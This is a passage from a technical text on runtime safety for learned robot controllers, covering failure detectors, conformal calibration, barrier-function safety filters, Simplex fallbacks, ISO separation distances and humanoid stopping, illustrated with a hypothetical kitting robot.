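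A behaviour guard checks what the robot is doing or about to do. One example is the distance check that saved the worker at the parts bin. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) develops others, which detect inconsistent actions and departures from normal task progress without needing recordings of failures. A progress check can catch a robot that smoothly repeats a useless motion, which a check for erratic movement would miss. But a behaviour guard often reacts late, because the bad behaviour has to start first. A smooth reach towards a bin also looks normal unless the guard detects the hand on the other side.

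For the strike hazard, the distance check has to meet the 0.1-second deadline. The other guards are more useful as early warnings, for example to make the robot slow down when the sun is low. The developer cannot multiply the three guards' miss rates to get a combined rate, since the same glare might cause all three to fail.

### From score to alarm in a learned detector

Engineers can write a distance check by hand, but nobody knows how to specify the activity inside a VLA's network that signals an impending failure, so researchers train detectors on examples. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector modelled on SAFE, a VLA failure detector from 2025. The tested detector's design follows the usual steps.

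The detector first computes a score that should be higher when the run is likely to fail. As the VLA turns camera images and an instruction into motion, its inner layers produce long lists of numbers. A second, much smaller network converts these numbers into the score. It is trained on recorded runs whose outcomes are known. One version scores each moment separately, and another also uses what came earlier in the run.

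A score of 0.4 has no meaning on its own, so the developer calibrates the detector on successful runs. Suppose the kitting robot fills 99 trays correctly. The developer records the highest score in each run, because a single score above the threshold triggers the alarm. The developer then sorts the 99 values and picks a threshold that only a few exceed, say 0.62. In operation, the monitor compares each new score with the threshold. If the scores in one run are 0.11, 0.19, 0.34 and 0.66, the fourth triggers the alarm.

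A run can be labeled "successful" and still be unsafe. A detector of this type learns to predict whether the task will fail, so a run in which the robot fills the tray but bumps a worker's elbow counts as a success. If such runs enter the calibration set, the threshold will treat them as normal. The developer has to remove them before calibration, which requires a record of contacts from some other source.

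### What conformal calibration guarantees

Conformal calibration is a rule for choosing the threshold so that the false-alarm rate has a known limit. For *n* successful runs and a target rate α, the developer sorts the highest scores from low to high and takes the one at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

With 99 runs and a 5% target, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th lowest value and four calibration runs exceed it. If the robot makes one more successful run under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 combined runs. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. This holds for any score, even a bad one, whatever the shape of its distribution.

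Small calibration sets limit the targets a developer can choose. A 5% target needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 99 runs and a 5% target, roughly one set in ten will give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 8% or more.

The guarantee covers false alarms on successful runs but not missed failures. A detector that outputs random scores would satisfy it. To limit misses in the same way, the developer would have to calibrate on failures. Meeting the kitting robot's limit of 4 in 10,000 would take at least 2,499 recorded dangerous commands, and the resulting threshold might be so low that the robot hardly moved.

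The argument also requires the new run to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that nothing about its score distinguishes it as the later one. A change in the environment breaks this condition if it changes the scores. For example, when staff switch to reflective sleeves, the scores of good runs may rise, in which case the 5% limit no longer applies. Retraining the VLA has the same effect because it changes the internal numbers that the detector uses. Repainting a wall the cameras never see leaves the condition intact. The calibration runs may also be unrepresentative from the start, for instance if the developer collected all 99 on one cloudy morning.

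### When an accurate alarm is not worth acting on

RESCUE (October 2026) tests whether acting on a monitor's alarms leaves the robot better off. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on simulated tabletop tasks, some with altered conditions such as sensor noise. They recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the robot and simulator. They returned to these saved states 128,340 times to try something else.

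From each saved state, the robot either continued or ran a short scripted recovery that froze the arm, sometimes released the object, and backed away before the VLA resumed. Of the 66 failed runs in the main OpenVLA-OFT test, only 14 contained any moment from which continuing had at least an even chance of success, on a cautious estimate. With the scripted recovery, 33 did. But on deliberately weakened versions of the VLA, the same script reduced the number of recoverable failures, in one case from 50 to 43 of the 51 failures. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on what the robot does after it.

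They also calculated whether stopping and restarting the task after an alarm would pay. One reset costs one unit, and a typical successful run takes time worth 0.1 units. A correct alarm saves the time that a doomed run would waste before its limit of 220 steps, whereas a false alarm costs a reset and another attempt. The two balance at

break-even false-alarm rate = (failed runs ÷ successful runs) × share of failures detected × time saved ÷ cost of a false alarm.

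One of the monitors measured how long the gripper had gone without moving more than a centimetre. On OpenVLA-OFT it detected 87.9% of failures, on average at step 133, which saved 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm used up the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. There were 0.159 failures for every success, so the break-even false-alarm rate is 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 ÷ 1.24, or about 1%. The measured rate was 7.25%, so each completed task took the equivalent of more resets with the monitor than without it. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

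The detector modelled on SAFE did worse. Its developers set the threshold for 5% false alarms on validation runs, but the rate averaged 26.5% on test runs. The test included held-out tasks, which probably explains much of the gap. A conformal threshold would be vulnerable to the same problem. If the kitting robot's false alarms rose from 5% to 26.5% of encounters, it would stop unnecessarily about every 11 minutes.

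The usual detector scores did little to reveal this. One common score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The stalled-gripper monitor scored 0.979. However, all 262 failed runs reached the 220-step limit, while a typical success took about 100 steps, so the monitor's count had more time to grow in the failed runs. When the researchers compared scores only within an early part of each task, the AUROC dropped to 0.637. Using the total number of steps in each run as the score gave an AUROC of 1.000, but that total isn't known until the run ends.

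Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, 61 of 75 verdicts on five standard measures of detection and timing were favourable to the monitors, but none of the combinations showed a clear saving over never intervening. The tests overlap, so the 75 verdicts aren't independent. Whether a monitor saves money depends on how often the policy fails. On the weakened VLAs, which failed more often, the SAFE-style detector saved money in three of six evaluations.

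The break-even rates do not apply to the kitting robot's strike hazard, because the study counts resets and lost time but no injuries. If the developer valued the harm prevented by a correct alarm at 1,000 resets, the formula would give a break-even rate above 100%, and stopping at every alarm would be worthwhile. The developer would then have to base the false-alarm limit on lost work and what people will tolerate. The lesson about timing still applies, since a correct alarm prevents no harm if it comes after the last useful moment.

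### Faults that develop faster than the evidence

A threshold calibrated on past runs depends on future runs resembling them. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) uses a method that needs no calibration runs. It starts from a barrier certificate, a function that assigns a nonnegative number to every state of the robot. The number must be at least 1 outside the safe region, and on average it must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the number at the starting state. For example, a robot that starts at 0.05 has at least a 95% chance of staying in the safe region.

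When a neural network learns this function from data, the condition about not rising may be false in places, or may become false when the robot or its surroundings change. The monitor tests it by betting against it. The evidence starts at 1, and after each step the monitor updates it:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + stake × rise in the barrier value).

The monitor sets the stake before it observes the step. If the barrier is valid, these bets cannot gain on average, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This result is "anytime-valid" because the limit holds however often the monitor checks during a run. For a 10% false-alarm limit, the monitor raises the alarm when the evidence reaches 10, which would happen at step 25 if each step multiplied the evidence by 1.1.

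This guarantee still holds if a change in the environment makes the barrier invalid, because the monitor is meant to detect that change. But a system can stay safe even when its barrier is invalid. In one simulated system, an added disturbance broke the barrier condition. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of a million runs, and none of those runs left the safe region. The alarms were statistically correct, but a worker waiting for the robot to restart would consider them false alarms.

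Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5 in simulation. They introduced six faults, including commands rotated by 90 or 180 degrees and a constant sideways force on the hand, and ran each fault 30 times. After an alarm, the robot locked its joints. They tried three thresholds, which trade early detection against false alarms:

| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs that left the safe region, of 180 |
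|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none needed | 83 |
| Starts near 3.7 and rises to 10 | about 27% | 19 |
| Stays at 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Starts near 546 and falls to 10 | 10% | 65 |

The best safety result therefore came from the threshold that does not keep to the 10% limit. None of the 30 fault-free runs raised an alarm under any setting. This is encouraging, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

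The monitor mostly missed faults that moved the arm quickly. With a force of 25 newtons in the drawer task, or with strongly rotated commands in the bowl task, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps (just under 2 seconds at 20 steps per second), before enough evidence had built up. The kitting robot's strike alarm has 0.1 seconds, or two steps at the same rate. A monitor of this kind would be too slow for that, but it might detect a slower problem, such as a gripper that has worked loose and pulls to one side.

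Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier than it would be on a real robot. The barrier received 134 exact measurements from the simulator, including object positions, which a real robot would have to estimate from its sensors. The experiment also introduced faults after the VLA's decision, by altering its commands or pushing the arm, so the results do not show how the monitor responds when the VLA itself commands the wrong motion.

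### Why a monitor's own log cannot score it

In *LabGuard* (2026), Yang, Ji and colleagues built a system that translates written laboratory rules into runtime checks. For example, it turns a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite into a check that blocks a robot from pouring one into a container that holds the other. In the main reported result, unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8%.

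Both figures come from robots with a guard. They compare two methods of translating the rules, a basic language model and the full system, so they do not measure what the guard adds to an unguarded robot. The guard also logged the violations in these live runs. If a translator leaves out a rule, the guard neither blocks the dangerous action nor records it. A lower count can therefore mean that the guard prevented more violations or that it detected fewer, and the log does not show which.

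In a separate test of the guard, Yang and colleagues scripted 70 unsafe scenarios and 30 safe ones, so they knew the right answers in advance. Sixteen of the unsafe scenarios involved hazards for which the system had no type of check, such as a reaction that generates heat, and every version missed all sixteen. The version that used rules translated and reviewed by people caught the other 54, while the full automatic system caught 41 of the 70.

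They also compared guarded and unguarded robots in a pouring task designed to go wrong. Violations fell from 2.8 per run without the guard to 0.6 with it. The main text describes the scoring as independent of the guard, but according to the appendix, the scorer replayed each run through the same compiled checks that the guard uses. This allows a fair count for the unguarded robot, but neither total includes hazards that the guard cannot recognise.

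The kitting robot's depth sensor has the same problem. If it fails to detect a reflective sleeve, the monitor's log will show no person, no alarm and no near miss. To learn that the arm came within 2 centimetres of the sleeve, the developer needs a measurement independent of that sensor, such as a motion-tracking system, a dummy hand that records force, or people who review separate video.

### A test procedure for the monitor

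Guerin and colleagues define three quantities for a monitor's effect on the whole system. Safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the robot loses because of the monitor. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the robot without a monitor.

Their simulated car shows why these figures should come from accidents rather than detection errors. The car had to brake for a pedestrian who stepped out between parked cars, in 53 variations with image faults such as smoke or sun flare. When they scored the monitor on whether it caught errors in the pedestrian detector, it appeared to remove about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. When they counted collisions in the same simulations, it had prevented only half the accidents and reduced the car's running time by 80%. The 80% figure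 is probably too high for most real systems, because the simulated car never started again once it had braked.

A false alarm can also cause harm. In another of their examples, a drone looks for an emergency landing site. If the monitor rejects a good site, the drone may have to come down by parachute wherever it is. A false alarm could also stop the kitting robot while its arm is pinning a worker's sleeve.

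A test of the kitting robot's monitor could then proceed as follows, with all numbers illustrative:

1. Fix the configuration and thresholds before the test begins. Calibrate on one set of runs and test on another, with workers, clothing and trays that the first set did not include.
2. For each kind of demand in the claim, inject faults that produce it. Examples are a command that drives the arm towards a dummy hand, a frozen camera image, a covered depth sensor and a slow processor. Include fast faults as well as slow ones, and vary the light and the speed of the hand.
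3. Collect dangerous motions that the VLA commands without any injected fault. At one every five hours, 1,000 hours of trials will yield only about 200, so simulation will have to supply most of them. They are worth the effort because the condition that misleads the VLA may also mislead the monitor. Report these results separately, or a large number of easy injected faults will hide them.
4. Record when each danger began, when the alarm came and when the arm stopped, using instruments that the monitor does not share. Count every alarm after the deadline as a miss. The average delay is less useful than the slowest cases, because a monitor that usually takes 0.05 seconds can still be too late once in a hundred demands.
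5. Run the robot through ordinary work, including crowded benches and low sun, to measure false alarms per hour. Check whether a simple timer or randomly timed stops would do as well as the monitor.
6. Repeat the same demands with the monitor switched off, in simulation or with a dummy hand, and compare the outcomes.

Suppose that 10,000 demands lead to 4,000 harmful contacts with the monitor off and 2 with it on. The safety gain is the 3,998 contacts prevented, and the residual hazard is the 2 that remain. The timing records show four late or missing alarms and one slow stop. In three of these five cases, the arm happened to miss the hand or touch it lightly. The monitor's result is still four late or missing alarms, because its claim limits how many alarms fail to come in time, whether or not anyone is hurt. Four in 10,000 only just meets the limit, and the evidence subclaim has to establish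 how much confidence that count supports.

If a worker needs two minutes to check and restart the robot after each stop, one false alarm an hour takes up about 3% of the robot's working time. At the SAFE-style detector's false alarm rate, the robot would lose nearly 18%. A production manager might well respond by raising the alarm threshold, and the miss rate measured in the test would then no longer apply to the robot in production.

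## How to state and test the controller claim

An alarm only helps if something then brings the kitting robot's arm to a safe stop. The controller subclaim covers this stop and states a limit on how often the VLA makes one necessary. With illustrative numbers, a testable version could read: "This claim covers the released configuration at the kitting benches, with loads up to 5 kilograms and arm speeds up to 0.5 metres per second. The VLA commands a motion that would strike a person in at most 1% of encounters. After an alarm, the fallback controller stops the arm within 0.2 seconds and 0.05 metres, keeps hold of the load, and holds the arm still until an authorised person restarts it. It fails to do this on at most 1 in 10,000 demands."

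### Counting the VLA's dangerous commands

The developer can establish the 1% figure only by counting dangerous commands over many realistic encounters. The braking routine is simple enough that engineers can calculate what it should do and then check the calculation on the real arm.

The 1% limit applies per encounter rather than per command. If the VLA issues 20 commands a second and an encounter lasts five seconds, each encounter contains 100 commands. If 1% of the VLA's commands were dangerous, it could create a demand in every encounter, a hundred times as often as the risk budget allows.

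The developer also needs a rule for deciding what would have happened without protection. On the real robot, the fallback controller stops the arm, so the developer can't see whether the VLA would have corrected itself. The developer could record the scene when the alarm goes off and simulate the VLA continuing from there. This requires an assumption about what the person does next, and the cautious assumption is that she keeps reaching.

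If a safety filter sits between the VLA and the motors, the developer should count the VLA's commands before the filter changes them. A count taken after the filter would depend on the depth sensor, which the monitor also uses. The developer would then credit the same sensor twice, once in the controller's 1% and once in the monitor's miss rate.

Restarts can also raise the number of demands. An arm that restarts in front of the same hand may receive the same dangerous command again, and the protection then has to work a second time. The risk budget assumes one demand per dangerous encounter, so the developer must either count the repeats or require the worker to clear the area before a restart.

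### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple one in reserve

Control engineers faced a similar problem before they used learned policies, when they wanted to try new, complicated controllers on machines that could hurt people. Their solution was the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components as a high-performance controller without any safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which controller is active. On the kitting robot, these are the VLA, the braking routine and the runtime monitor.

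The simple controller does not have to do the complex controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex. The braking routine cannot fill a tray, but it does so little that engineers can analyse it thoroughly.

The switching rule is harder to design, because the switch has to happen while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a hand approaches the kitting robot's moving arm at 1 metre per second, and the brakes work perfectly. If braking starts when the gap is 0.25 metres, the arm stops just as the hand reaches it. If braking starts at 0.20 metres, the hand meets the arm after about 0.15 seconds, while the arm is still moving at about 0.12 metres per second.

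Engineers therefore have to work out in advance the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe. At each check, the monitor must determine whether the robot could leave this set before the next chance to switch. Real-time reachability analysis does this by calculating every state the robot could reach in that time. The kitting robot's alarm limit of 0.4 metres comes from a short calculation of this kind.

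A cautious estimate of the recoverable states makes the robot less useful. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out that the complex controller can operate freely only within the region where the safe controller is proven to recover. If engineers can prove recovery from only half of the states where it would work, the robot switches to the safe controller unnecessarily in the other half. For mobile robots, they prepare several safe controllers and construct the region during operation, according to the context. In their tests, this approach stayed safe under injected faults and also protected a robot run by a policy trained to imitate demonstrations.

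The two controllers must also be independent. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) extends Simplex to self-driving vehicles and gives the supervisor its own sensors. The supervisor also plans safety manoeuvres continuously, so that one is ready when control switches to it. It is responsible for handling faults in the main driving system, but the paper leaves open whether it could also compensate for that system's limited performance, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian when nothing has broken.

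This open question concerns exactly the errors that a VLA makes. The strike hazard has a fairly good answer, because a depth sensor can measure the distance to a hand without any scene understanding. Finding a simple check is much harder when a VLA puts a sharp part into a tray point up.

### A safety filter and its inequality

Simplex replaces the VLA's command completely. A safety filter leaves the VLA in charge and changes a command only as far as necessary. Many filters rely on a control barrier function, which assigns a number h to each state of the robot. The number is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For each safe state, there must be at least one possible command that satisfies the inequality

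rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h,

where γ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The general theory allows other functions of h on the right-hand side.

Far inside the safe set, h is large and can fall quickly. As h approaches zero, the inequality allows it to fall only slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all, so the robot can't cross the boundary. According to *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), the main result of the theory is that if such a function exists, some choice of commands keeps the robot in the safe set permanently. Requiring that h never fall would also keep the robot safe, but an arm that followed this rule could never move closer to anything. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) explains that the rule is too restrictive inside the safe set.

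Take an arm moving in a straight line towards a hand that is not moving. The gap is d, the arm's speed is v, and its strongest braking is b = 2.5 metres per second squared, which is what the kitting robot needs to stop from 0.5 metres per second in 0.2 seconds. Braking from speed v uses up a distance of v² ÷ 2b, so the gap left after an emergency stop is

h = d − v² ÷ 2b.

If the command is an acceleration a towards the hand, h changes at the rate −v − (v × a ÷ b). Putting this into the inequality and rearranging gives the largest acceleration the filter may allow:

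a ≤ b × (γ × h ÷ v − 1).

With γ = 2 per second and the arm moving at 0.5 metres per second, the limits are:

| Gap to the hand | Gap left after an emergency stop (h) | Largest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 m | 0.40 m | 1.5 m/s² (may speed up) |
| 0.30 m | 0.25 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 0.15 m | 0.10 m | −1.5 m/s² (must brake) |
| 0.05 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² (must brake fully) |

The filter compares the VLA's command with this limit. At a gap of 0.30 metres, it would pass on a command to hold speed but change a command to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared into one to hold speed. A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier. With γ = 1, the arm would already have to brake at 1.25 metres per second squared at that gap.

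In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) built filters of this kind for an industrial arm working near a moving person. Their h is the smallest distance they predict between arm and person during an emergency stop, minus a 0.25-metre margin. The filter recalculates h 500 times a second from the person's measured position, speed and acceleration. When the more elaborate of their two filters finds no acceptable command, for instance because a sensor reading came late, the arm brakes as hard as it can.

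The baseline for the filters was a conventional speed limiter, which keeps the arm on its path and slows it according to its current distance from the person. In a 15,000-second simulation of a pick-and-place task, the limiter completed 41 laps and the simpler filter completed 994. The simpler filter did so by letting the arm swerve off its path, which could bring it into contact with a wall or a second worker. The more elaborate filter limits these detours and reduced the average path error by 63%. The person's movements came from a recording, so the comparison does not show how people react to an arm that moves to avoid them.

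A filter can also trap the robot. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) describes how the robot can settle in a place where the filter's corrections exactly cancel its progress towards the goal. A kitting robot caught in this way would stay motionless in front of a bin.

### The conditions behind the proof

The barrier argument protects a worker only as far as its equations describe the robot accurately. In the braking example, a heavy load might reduce the strongest braking from 2.5 to 2 metres per second squared. The arm then needs 0.0625 metres to stop instead of 0.05. If the filter waits until h is zero to brake, as it is allowed to, the arm travels more than a centimetre into the space where the hand is.

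Sensing errors have the same effect. If the depth reading is 0.1 seconds old, the arm has moved 0.05 metres since it was taken, and a hand moving towards the arm has moved farther. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) notes that existing safety filters rely on either perfect knowledge of the robot's state or an estimate whose accuracy is always known. A filter that depends on a camera has neither when the camera faces low sun.

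The proof also assumes that the motors carry out the command and that the computer recalculates it often enough. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the robot still stays within a relaxed version of the safe set despite small disturbances. The developer can allow for this relaxation by adding a margin to h, but has to justify the margin's size with measurements of the real arm.

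If a person walks into a stopped arm that has nowhere to retreat, no margin or motor command can prevent contact. The claim should therefore be that the arm will not strike a person while the arm is moving. Contact with a stationary arm needs a separate argument, for example about sharp edges.

A different kind of proof can cover the software that switches between controllers. In a method described by Yan and colleagues, engineers draw the control software as a state machine and write each requirement in structured English, which a program translates into a formal statement. A model checker then searches the model's possible behaviour for violations, while a theorem prover derives properties by logical deduction. Their case studies include a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle and a mail delivery robot.

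For the kitting robot, one requirement could be that after an alarm, no command from the VLA reaches the motors until an authorised person resets the robot. The model can represent the VLA as a component that may send any command at any moment, so nobody has to predict the network's behaviour. A successful check would rule out errors such as a VLA command that entered the queue before the alarm and restarts the arm afterwards. The check applies only to the model, so the developer still has to show that the installed software matches the model. It also gives no information about brake wear. The method's practical advantage is that the program can repeat the check automatically whenever the software model changes.

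### The separation distance from a walking person

Industrial safety engineers have a standard way to calculate how far a moving robot must stay from a person. The protective separation distance adds up everything that can happen between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the robot stands still. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms, which come from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066:

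S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, T_r the reaction time and T_s the stopping time. S_s is the distance the robot travels while stopping. The allowance C covers how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that moves at 1.0 metre per second, twice the speed of the kitting robot's arm. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm then takes 0.3 seconds to stop, decelerating at a constant rate. The allowances add up to 0.2 metres.

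| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Robot's movement before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot's movement while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | | 0.20 m |
| Separation distance | | 1.09 m |

If detection takes 0.4 seconds longer, the person and the arm approach each other at full speed for that time. This adds 0.4 × (1.6 + 1.0) = 1.04 metres and nearly doubles the distance, to 2.13 metres. A slow vision model can therefore increase the floor space needed by more than weak brakes would.

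According to IBF Solutions, the content of ISO/TS 15066 is now part of ISO 10218-2, so a developer should take the exact terms of the formula from there. The person's speed comes from ISO 13855:2024. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives it as 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching arm, although 1.6 may replace 2 at distances above half a metre. BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024) notes that the new edition adds a calculation for mobile machines that people may approach from any direction.

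These values show a weakness in the kitting robot's claims. With a person moving at 1.6 metres per second, an arm at 0.5, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a stopping time of 0.2 and the same allowances, the formula gives 0.78 metres, but the robot's monitor reacts at only 0.4. The monitor also covers hands moving at up to 1 metre per second, which is half the standard's value for a reaching arm. A worker who snatches a part from the bin may well move faster than the monitor's limit.

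The developer could raise the limit to 0.78 metres, but somebody at a shared bench is nearly always that close, so the arm would hardly move. The alternative is power and force limiting, which lets the robot touch a person as long as the contact stays below an injury threshold. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) shows how to convert this threshold into a speed limit that depends on the moving mass and the part of the body. A kitting robot whose arm moves slowly enough near people could meet its top claim even when a hand moves too fast for the monitor to respond in time. The speed limit would have to hold whatever the VLA commands, and a sharp part in the gripper could still injure someone.

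### Safety-rated stops and performance levels

The braking routine depends on switches, wires and processors that can fail. Under machinery standards, a safety function, such as a protective stop, has a performance level (PL) from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level depends on the probability of a dangerous failure per hour of operation, how much redundancy the design has, what share of dangerous faults the system detects by itself, and how well the design prevents a single cause from disabling both redundant channels.

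*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a Siemens emergency stop as a reference. It consists of a stop device, a safety controller and two contactors, which are heavy switches that cut the power. Together they have a calculated rate of 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours, which corresponds to PL e. The two contactors contribute only about a fifth of that rate.

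Standards also distinguish stops by what happens to the machine's power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop uses power to brake and then cuts it, while a category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. The kitting robot's controlled braking belongs in category 1 or 2, depending on whether the motors lose power afterwards.

SICK's *More safety for humans and machines* explains that the previous robot standard often demanded PL d for everything, while the new edition sets the level for each safety function, including each stop, according to its risk. Suppose the kitting robot's stop only just reaches PL d, with one dangerous failure per million hours, and the VLA creates a demand about every five hours. If each failure prevents one stop before somebody notices and repairs it, the stop fails on 5 in a million demands, which is a twentieth of the fallback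 controller's allowance.

The remaining nineteen twentieths are available for problems that the rating does not cover, such as a load heavier than any in the braking tests. The performance level also does not depend on the VLA, so a PL e stop would have the same rating even if the policy aimed the robot at people in every encounter. The rating does not cover whether a learned detector will recognise a gloved hand and trigger the stop. Buyers can easily misread "PL d safety stop" on a data sheet as a statement about the whole robot.

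### Robots for which stopping is dangerous

A humanoid that loses power mid-stride falls over. It needs its motors, its sensors and usually a learned balancing policy to stand still, so it doesn't fit the assumption so far that a stationary robot is safe. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a work cell around a Unitree G1 humanoid, with a certified light curtain and safety controller that signal the robot to stop when someone enters. They could account for every part of the chain up to the wireless stop signal. After that, the stop depends on the manufacturer's balancing policy, which has no known failure rate and therefore no performance level.

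The robot took between 0.3 and 1.0 seconds to stop, depending partly on where it was in its step. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if one foot is in the air, it has to place that foot first. Braking too hard can cause a fall. The whole chain took up to about 1.1 seconds, in which a walking person covers 1.76 metres, more than the width of the 3 by 1.5 metre cell. The communication link was also interrupted in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds in all twelve trials. This is a good sign, but twelve trials are too few to rule out rare falls.

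In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (October 2026), Feng, Singh and colleagues apply the Simplex idea to this problem. Their monitor tracks the same model of humanoid while it walks, and hands control to a balancing policy when the robot is about to lose the ability to recover. A neural network learns from simulated runs how close the balancing policy will come to a steady upright posture within 3 seconds. The training data has to include states near the limit of recovery, which ordinary walking rarely produces, so they trained a second policy to push the simulated robot into unfamiliar states that it might still survive. The monitor switches to the balancing policy when the predicted outcome is bad or when the state is too unfamiliar for a reliable prediction.

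They tested it in simulation on a healthy walking policy and on one they had degraded with noisy and missing sensor data. In each of 4,096 trials per setting, they pushed the robot for a random time up to a maximum:

| Longest push | Healthy walker falls, without monitor | Healthy walker falls, with monitor | Degraded walker falls, without monitor | Degraded walker falls, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
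| No push | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.1 s | 0.6% | 0.4% | 37.7% | 11.7% |
| 0.2 s | 5.9% | 4.6% | 43.6% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 s | 12.2% | 8.9% | 47.8% | 20.8% |

The monitor clearly helped the degraded walker. But it switched controllers in more than 93% of those trials, so much of the benefit may come from replacing a bad controller with a better one almost every time, rather than from switching at the right moment. With the healthy walker, it caused no unnecessary switches during undisturbed walking and predicted every fall. Most of the falls happened anyway, presumably because the balancing policy couldn't handle the strongest pushes either.

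Feng and colleagues expect fewer falls on a real robot than in simulation, because their simulation varied friction, mass and sensor noise more than one machine would experience. Their hardware demonstration was qualitative, so it did not measure how often a real robot falls. They also state that the learned predictions are uncalibrated, so a developer cannot treat them as probabilities in a safety case. Under the strongest pushes, a confident prediction of failure came on average 0.58 seconds before the torso hit the ground. That may be enough time for the robot to fall less harmfully, but probably not for a bystander to get clear.

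Törngren and colleagues argued in 2018 that a self-driving car should not simply stop after a critical error, because it might be in a tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway. They wanted its supervisor to be able to steer it to the side of the road. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street while attempting such a manoeuvre. According to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, the taxi's perception system misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

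Pulling over is sensible after most errors, but it was the worst choice with a person trapped by the car. The car would still have passed a test that only checked whether it reached the roadside. The fallback needs enough reliable information to tell such situations apart, or a default that does little harm when it can't. The kitting robot has the same choice after a contact. An arm that automatically retracts may free a trapped hand or pull on a caught sleeve, so holding still until someone checks is probably the better default, as long as the arm does not keep pressing.

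### Keeping a fallback available

A robot can avoid some of these dilemmas by staying out of situations it can't safely leave. Sinha and colleagues do this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. At every step, their controller makes one plan that continues the task and another that leads to a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe even without its learned perception. Both plans must start with the same action, so if perception fails after that action, the robot has already taken the first step of the recovery plan.

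In one simulation, a drone had to cross a busy road, and landing was its only safe response to losing its vision. One controller looked for a landing place only after the vision failed, and it landed the drone on the road. The fallback-safe controller slowed down on the near side and crossed only once it had a plan for landing on the far side. In another simulation, the drone was about to land when its vision failed, and the safe response was to fly away.

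The guarantee holds only if disturbances such as wind stay within known limits, the sensors that remain after the failure are accurate, and the monitor raises the alarm by the time the perception error becomes too large for the planner to tolerate. The drone simulations used a monitor that was perfect by design, so they demonstrate the planning but not the detection.

The kitting robot could use the same rule when it passes a fire exit. Before entering the doorway, it should have a plan to reach the other side using only its wheel sensors, in case its cameras fail halfway. If a person then steps in front of it, the plan to clear the exit conflicts with the need to stop. The developer has to decide in advance which hazard takes priority. Stopping for the person seems right, because someone can push the robot away from the exit later.

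### Testing the controller

Tests of the kitting robot's fallback controller should begin with the conditions that make stopping hardest. Engineers fit brakes worn to their permitted limit, load the gripper with 5 kilograms, extend the arm fully and run it at 0.5 metres per second. They then measure the time and distance of each stop and check that the load stays in the gripper. A stop that takes 0.25 seconds instead of 0.2 fails the test, because the monitor's alarm deadline leaves no spare time for a hand moving at the highest speed it covers.

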